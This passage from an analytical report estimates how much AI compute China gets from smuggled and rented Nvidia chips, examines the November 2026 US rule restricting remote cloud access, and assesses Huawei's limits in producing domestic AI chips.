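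The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI's model uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes that a typical seller handles about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit for April to July 2025, when the US restrictions on the H20 pushed up demand. It then adds about a fifth for chips that users arrange to import without a trader. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

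Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the first, and notes that this narrows the range and raises the median. Both calculations draw on some of the same press reports, so they are not independent enough to justify the narrower range. The real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million, and closer to the ranges that each calculation gives alone.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was likely because China had a long record of acquiring restricted American technology and Nvidia's chips were better and more plentiful than the legal alternatives. Their model covered only 2024, and ChinaTalk later extended it to 2025. The table gives the median estimates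 as Epoch AI reports them.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because they assume different mixes of chip models. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes that more were older H100s. Epoch AI's assumption seems better because the indictment and press reports from that year both mention large numbers of Blackwells.

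The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from the model behind it. The CNAS estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 17,000 to 772,000 chips for 2024.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026 and considers it consistent with smuggling. Importers have less reason to hide smuggled servers from Chinese customs because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

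At the prices Epoch AI used for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 30% of its median estimate for all smuggling. The gap could have other causes, such as differences in how the two countries record goods that only pass through Malaysia. It could also include chips from cases already in Epoch AI's database, so it shouldn't be added to the 660,000. Still, the gap makes an estimate of total smuggling far below 200,000 H100e harder to believe.

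Investigators can trace only a small part of this trade chip by chip. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors moving through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, counting only records that named the chips. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June and 30 servers, worth $12.2 million, in October 2026. Malaysia has required permits to export or re-export such chips since 2025. The October shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap in the trade statistics, so seizures are little help in estimating the total.

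### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent foreign chips in other people's data centres, and we know even less about how many. In May 2026, Cassia King estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

The upper figure is all the computing power that cloud companies might have available to rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and removing the chips that serve the leading American AI laboratories left about 11 million. King then examined a remaining group of smaller buyers and reduced the total to about 9 million. The calculation includes no evidence that Chinese customers use most of these chips, and many other companies rent them too.

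The lower figure adds up the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King considers it the more likely figure if those reports are accurate. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that tells the US government. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is only one and a half times King's lower figure, which suggests that the true number is much nearer the bottom of the range.

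Individual contracts vary greatly in size. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. By the speed measure in US export rules, those chips equal about 34,000 H100e, so about 20 such deals would add up to King's lower figure. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have contracts lasting five to seven years.

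The Institute for Progress estimates that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Of the institute's total of 4.6 million H100e, that is about 1 million rented and 0.9 million smuggled. The smuggling figure is higher than Epoch AI's 660,000, but it includes most of an additional year.

In ChinaTalk's April count, rented chips made up 36% of the total and smuggled chips 16%. The institute's figure for rented chips is almost the same, but its total is much larger, so its lower percentage for renting doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

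### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict this renting through an interim final rule from BIS, which took effect immediately, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The American law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

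The main provision applies to anyone who supplies controlled chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States. They need a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary also counts.

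Suppliers can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. They must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits:

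1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

By the same calculation, 334 B200s are enough to exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the limit and this way of counting sites as key issues that companies should consider commenting on.

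This limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. The Tencent contract in Japan is about 45 times the limit, and even INF Tech's 2,300 chips are nearly seven times the limit. The rule therefore covers ordinary inference and smaller training projects as well as the largest training runs. Its main exception is for data centres whose only service to Chinese companies is running commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products or videos. The exporter must still report these arrangements.

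A licence may also be necessary for chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre begins using its chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit, whoever makes the change needs authorisation. Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then risk losing access to future exports. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licences it grants.

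A separate provision requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk that chips there will end up with prohibited users. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister also said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

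The rule came out while allegations about Nvidia's links with Megaspeed were increasing pressure in Washington for tighter controls, but BIS's announcement doesn't mention either company.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law lets BIS regulate chip rentals. Export controls traditionally apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends none of these to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law.

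BIS now argues that some renting has been illegal since 2023. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads this as covering a data centre where a Chinese company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. It urges companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

Tan and Epoch AI both described renting abroad as generally legal in the spring of 2026. In May 2025 BIS had warned that supplying a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence use or use in weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That was a warning about particular uses, not a general ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

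BIS's case is probably strongest for new exports. Six months before the rule, Tan wrote that the agency could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the chips they import. Its case is weaker where it tries to control services from chips that left the United States years ago. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision doesn't identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. A court might therefore uphold the controls on new chips but reject some of the demands on existing data centres.

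### Arguments over restricting cloud access

The main argument for restricting rentals is consistency. If selling an advanced chip to a Chinese company endangers US security, renting it the same chip in Malaysia creates much of the same danger. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but Tan considers rented chips more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. Renting also gives China access to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell there. David Feith, who supports export controls, argues in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the controls work because Chinese chips are much weaker and access to large amounts of compute increasingly determines who leads in AI. If he is right, unrestricted renting undermines the controls.

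Supporters also expect the restrictions to help Washington in negotiations. A Chinese company that can rent a B200 has little reason to want an H200, so blocking rentals would make H200 licences more valuable. This advantage depends on Beijing wanting those chips, and its decision to block most H200 imports suggests it may prefer to endure a shortage.

One objection to this restriction is that the United States can use it only once. Before November 2026 it could threaten to cut off rentals if Chinese AI became more dangerous, and now it has less to threaten China with. Another objection is that the cutoff may encourage China to develop its own chips faster. This seems weaker, because Beijing was already pressing companies to use domestic chips while they could still rent foreign ones.

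China could also retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. Beijing responded to this and to US tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. The threat is serious because China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

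Opponents also worry that data centres in Southeast Asia will switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. That could happen eventually, but China doesn't have enough AI chips for its own companies and has few to export. Enforcement is a more immediate problem. BIS already struggles to monitor hardware shipments, and cloud companies will have to do much of the customer checking themselves, though they lose revenue if they turn customers away.

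Some opponents would rather let Chinese companies keep renting from American providers because US intelligence agencies might learn what those companies are developing. The November rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, which partly preserves this possibility but also leaves a large gap. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. They have probably avoided doing so because they fear surveillance, but the rule gives them a stronger reason to accept that risk.

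The Institute for Progress earlier forecast that Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million H100e in 2027. If the rule cut off all of that, they would still have 6 million, compared with about 3.6 million inside China in 2026. This rough estimate describes an extreme case, because some data centres will obtain licences and others will stay below the limit. It also assumes that smuggling and domestic production continue as the institute forecast.

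The loss would hurt smaller developers more than large ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business to pay for scarce chips, and they need to keep releasing new models to attract investment.

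## How many AI chips can China make, and what limits it?

Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is less than 4% of the about 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to deliver. Other Chinese designers add much less. HBM is the main shortage in 2026, but by 2028 the slower speed of each Chinese chip will limit total output in H100e almost as much.

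### Design

Huawei's domestic rivals include Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu, Biren and MetaX. Everbright Securities, a broker cited in the Hindustan Times, estimates that Huawei took about a fifth of China's AI processor market in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier.

Manufacturing limits China more than design does. In the Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, says China has made significant progress in designing high-end chips but still lags in advanced manufacturing. The Global Times is a state newspaper that usually stresses Chinese successes, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

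For a while Huawei got around this weakness by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, despite the US rules. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. In September 2025 they expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. The newer Ascend 950 depends mostly on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs).

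### Processor dies

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and a chance of error.

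SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. It found that SMIC had increased the density again, but that the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign competitors. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" refer to generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

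Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the relationship is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

At the same defect rate, larger dies have lower yields. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone die would yield 12% on an 800 mm² die. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 665 mm² die in the 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² die in the 950. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the 910C dies or 143 of the 950 dies, so it would produce about 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. The 70% is only an illustration, and there is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield on Ascend dies in 2026.

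Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging and each wafer yields 50 good dies, Huawei needs:

1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 4,500 wafers a month

That is about 7% of SMIC's forecast capacity. Even if the true yield were half as high, Huawei would need only 15%. Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025.

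Others still consider SMIC a serious constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls its limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate problem than design. SMIC is China's only foundry at this level. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7% of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That figure includes SMIC's older processes, so it is weak evidence that the 7 nm lines are nearly full, but 15 designers and Huawei's phone division all want capacity on those lines. Huawei may get enough wafers while smaller designers wait, and SMIC's capacity could limit everyone once memory becomes easier to obtain.

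### Memory

HBM is harder for China to make than processor dies. A manufacturer has to thin several memory dies, stack them and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical channels, and a fault in any layer can ruin the stack.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is also the main domestic source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT would soon begin limited production of HBM3E, the type that brought in most of the world's HBM revenue at the time, even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. At SK Hynix, the market leader, about 70% is usable. The Reuters report, carried in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, relies on two unnamed people. One of them said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. According to the Hindustan Times, only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3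 is usable.

CXMT has plenty of wafers. It runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But SemiAnalysis expects it to devote only 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. One reason may be profit. Ordinary memory is scarce worldwide, and CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Moving wafers to HBM means giving up sales at that margin, and most of the HBM it makes currently fails. CXMT is building a $2.5 billion plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due by the end of the year.

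XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line produces anything. Huawei says it designs its own HBM and doesn't name the manufacturer.

The shortage has already raised prices. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX increased their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in 2026, partly because of memory costs. HBM obtained through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory is the tightest limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM and didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

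### Packaging

The last step is to join the processor dies and memory in one package. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done this kind of work for foreign customers for decades, so packaging limits China less than memory does. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascend chips still worked after packaging.

Packaging will become harder as Huawei's chips grow. Since SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei has to improve performance by putting more silicon in each package. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good dies and scarce HBM. TSMC is also moving to larger packages and can already assemble very large ones for Nvidia. If Huawei's suppliers can't keep up, packaging could limit production even if Huawei has enough dies and memory.

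### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI calculated how many chips each source of memory could support, matching the memory to the Ascend models that can use it. The table gives these chip counts in H100e, using the earlier ratios of 0.505 for the 950 and 0.77 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
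| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's published total is 880,000 H100e. The small difference probably comes from a slightly higher speed rating for the 910C.

The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, because its memory is only half as fast as the 910C's and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. This inference is reasonable but not certain. Tom's Hardware says a Huawei card built on the 950PR has 112 GB of HBM. If that is correct, either China makes far more HBM than Epoch AI thinks or Huawei has more foreign HBM left.

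For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with the HBM that Chinese companies bought before the controls of December 2024:

1. They bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, about 166 million GB.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 122 million GB, including what it lost in packaging.
3. The remaining 45 million GB, again allowing for packaging losses, is enough for about 280,000 chips with 128 GB each.
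4. HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile that Huawei would otherwise have used that year, which leaves enough for another 150,000 chips in 2026.

The 240,000 figure depends on CXMT's output, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of it. The 80,000 figure is the most speculative. To estimate it, Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, and converted the excess revenue into memory at $15 per GB. Epoch AI describes the result as a scenario.

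Less than half of the compute in the table depends on foreign HBM, and only 14% depends on Chinese HBM. CXMT's yields therefore have little effect on the 2026 total. If CXMT and XMC delivered no usable HBM this year, Huawei's output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e. The yields matter much more from 2027, when the old stockpile will be gone.

On average, each Nvidia chip in 2026 counts as 3.9 H100e and each Huawei Ascend chip as 0.59. Nvidia also makes 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as Huawei, so its total output in H100e is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Across its uncertainty range, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

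### Why Chinese memory alone keeps output near 1%

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would grow about eightfold, from about 121,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's would grow from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's output would rise only from about 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's.

The gap in compute is how many times more usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Nvidia has, multiplied by how many times more compute it gets from each gigabyte.

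2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

China's supply of memory should grow quickly. Epoch AI, following SemiAnalysis, expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and expects its yields to rise. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. In 2028 most of Nvidia's output should be Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be about nine times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960 at 4-bit precision, with slightly less memory. Huawei can't match that speed without using much more silicon per chip, because SMIC's transistors are much larger. Extra memory therefore adds less and less to Huawei's total computing power compared with Nvidia's.

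A few assumptions affect these numbers most:

- Timing: Epoch AI treats the figures for CXMT's wafers as the rate reached at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two choices cut the estimate for 2026 by a factor of four. They seem right for a company that is still expanding, but the effect shrinks in later years.
- Yield: Output rises and falls in proportion to it. Both reports of CXMT's poor yields appeared after Epoch AI published its estimate, and they make its figures for 2026 and 2027 look more likely to be too high than too low.
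- Nvidia's memory: Epoch AI assumes 256 GB for each Rubin Ultra. Nvidia originally planned about 1 TB. If it returned to that plan, the same supply of HBM would make only about a quarter as many of these chips, and the gap in 2028 would be nearer 25-fold than 100-fold.
- Other limits: Epoch AI assumes that Huawei always has enough processor dies and packaging. If it doesn't, its output will be lower.

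The 1% also excludes chips with slower memory, which supply 43% of Huawei's compute in 2026, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it will use such memory in later chips, but a new roadmap Huawei published in September 2026 suggests that it will. The table uses the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, and the last column is calculated from them.

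| Chip | Planned release | Speed at 8 bits (petaflops) | Speed at 4 bits (petaflops) | Memory | Bandwidth | H100e per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.39 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.35 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 0.35 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 0.53 |
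| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 0.63 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 0.95 |

The 960PR has the same ratio of memory bandwidth to capacity as the 950PR, so Huawei may be planning to use the same cheaper type of memory. If it does, its total output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above Epoch AI's 1% figure.

Huawei moved up the 960DT's release by three quarters, to early 2027. That helps customers who need a faster chip, but it won't necessarily increase the total compute Huawei can produce. Each 960DT is twice as fast as a 950DT but uses twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As long as HBM is the limit, the same supply makes half as many chips with the same total compute. The 970 and 980 would provide more compute per gigabyte of HBM.

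### How other estimates compare

Patel and colleagues made the most specific forecast before 2026, and it was partly right. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends that year, and Epoch AI now estimates that it shipped 800,000. Epoch AI uses some SemiAnalysis data, so its estimate is not an independent check. They expected output to fall in 2026 as the foreign HBM ran out. They forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not reach a million chips without smuggling.

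Huawei's output seems instead to have almost doubled. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The forecast for Chinese HBM still looks accurate, since Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM is close to the lower end of the forecast. But the foreign stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei found a use for slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. They may still be right about those uses, because Huawei sells the 950PR, which has the slower memory, mainly for prefill and recommendation.

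*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a middle case and an aggressive case for Huawei's output. In the middle case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles each number. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches the aggressive case, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the two. The middle case started too low partly because official estimates were also too low. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire also reported that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that appears to be its forecast for 2026.

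Even so, McGuire's conclusion barely depends on the number of chips. In his aggressive case, Huawei's compute still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster.

The Institute for Progress gives a lower estimate for 2026 than Epoch AI. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites the institute's range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The B300, an Nvidia chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision, so Huawei's range equals roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

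| Estimate | Published | Huawei's output in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM | Not given |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | By June 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1% to 2% of US output |
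| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia |

Estimates of Huawei's output differ several-fold, but every comparison puts it at 4% or less. The comparisons agree partly because they share data, especially Huawei's and Nvidia's published specifications and SemiAnalysis' figures for memory.

### How Chinese suppliers can win the home market

UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is compatible with their output being 1% to 4% of Nvidia's, since their share of the Chinese market can rise simply because foreign companies sell less there.

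Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even if they sell no more chips. Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 chips, of which 40 are Chinese and 60 are foreign. If foreign sales then fall to 4 and Chinese sales stay at 40, the Chinese share rises to 91%, but customers get fewer than half as many chips as before. The real market is moving in this direction because the US and Chinese governments now block most sales of Nvidia's chips in China. Chinese customers therefore have to rely on what domestic companies can make. Tencent and others are expected to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027.

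Domestic suppliers can also earn record profits in a shortage. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related products that beat SMIC's expectations were power, memory and controller chips, so the revenue is a poor guide to its output of AI processors.

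Cambricon and T-Head add to China's AI chip output but compete with Huawei for memory and wafers. Cambricon's chips are popular with Chinese internet companies, especially ByteDance. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's chips now that renting foreign ones is harder. Epoch AI expects this competition to reduce the share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory that goes to Huawei from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

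If those rivals got as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does, their 35% share of CXMT's output would add nearly 500,000 H100e in 2028. All Chinese designers would then make about 1.5 million H100e with Chinese HBM, or about 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

### More memory by 2030

China's most promising way to get more compute is to make much more HBM. CXMT is building factories in Shanghai and Hefei and negotiating funding for another in Beijing. Together, these could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. The share of its capacity used for HBM could rise from about 9% in 2026 to more than 30% in 2030. YMTC, which mainly makes flash memory for storage, also plans to produce ordinary memory.

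Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that Chinese companies together process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above one outside estimate of 1.4 million. If 30% of these went to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China would have 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2030.

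In that year alone, Huawei would produce several times as much compute as China probably has today, and perhaps nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. That would still be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make two years earlier, in 2028.

Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation. It assumed that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980 and guessed that the chip would run at 16 petaflops at 4 bits. Huawei's newer figure is 28 petaflops at 4 bits but only 7.2 at 8 bits, slightly less than half of Epoch AI's 4-bit guess. Because H100e is based on 8-bit speed, the new specifications would lower the estimate by about a tenth. The 980 would still be much better for 4-bit inference than Epoch AI assumed, although Nvidia's newer chips are also much faster at that precision.

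Even with enough memory, Huawei might not have enough processor dies to reach this output. 12 million to 18 million H100e equals 24 million to 36 million Ascend 950s, or 48 million to 71 million of today's dies. If N+4 gets 20% more out of the same area, and die yields and packaging losses stay as assumed above, SMIC would need roughly 83,000 to 124,000 wafers a month for Huawei alone. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields would considerably reduce the number of wafers needed, but in this scenario SMIC becomes at least as important a constraint as CXMT.

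### Stacked logic

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which splits a processor into two or more stacked layers. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without shrinking them. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die, which saves power and allows higher speeds.

The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps in HBM can provide. Hybrid bonding can provide them by pressing the copper contacts of two dies directly together. China has a reasonable base for this, since YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips and US controls don't cover most of the necessary bonding machines. The controls do cover some of the tools for filling the vertical channels with metal, which become more important with three or more layers.

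Huawei has begun with phone chips. It reports that its first folded Kirin processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and runs up to 13% faster. The power and speed gains come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once. Huawei expects density to rise slowly until 2030 and then jump to 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, about the density of a future 1.4 nm process. Two layers of today's transistors could provide at most about 310 million, so the jump probably requires a third layer or a denser process.

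AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Larger dies also produce fewer working stacks. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Manufacturers can raise yields by testing dies before joining them, but this doesn't solve the heat problem.

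Huawei's first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, its method of stacking logic, is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a 1.6 nm process. Stacking doesn't reduce the number of wafers Huawei needs, because SMIC has to make every layer. It can make each chip faster, but it can't greatly increase total computing power without more wafers or better yields.

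### Chinese lithography

A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC print smaller transistors with fewer exposures. Epoch AI expects China to succeed in producing these machines only after 2030. Even then, SMIC would need many of them, and time to raise its yields, before the machines affected the supply of AI chips.

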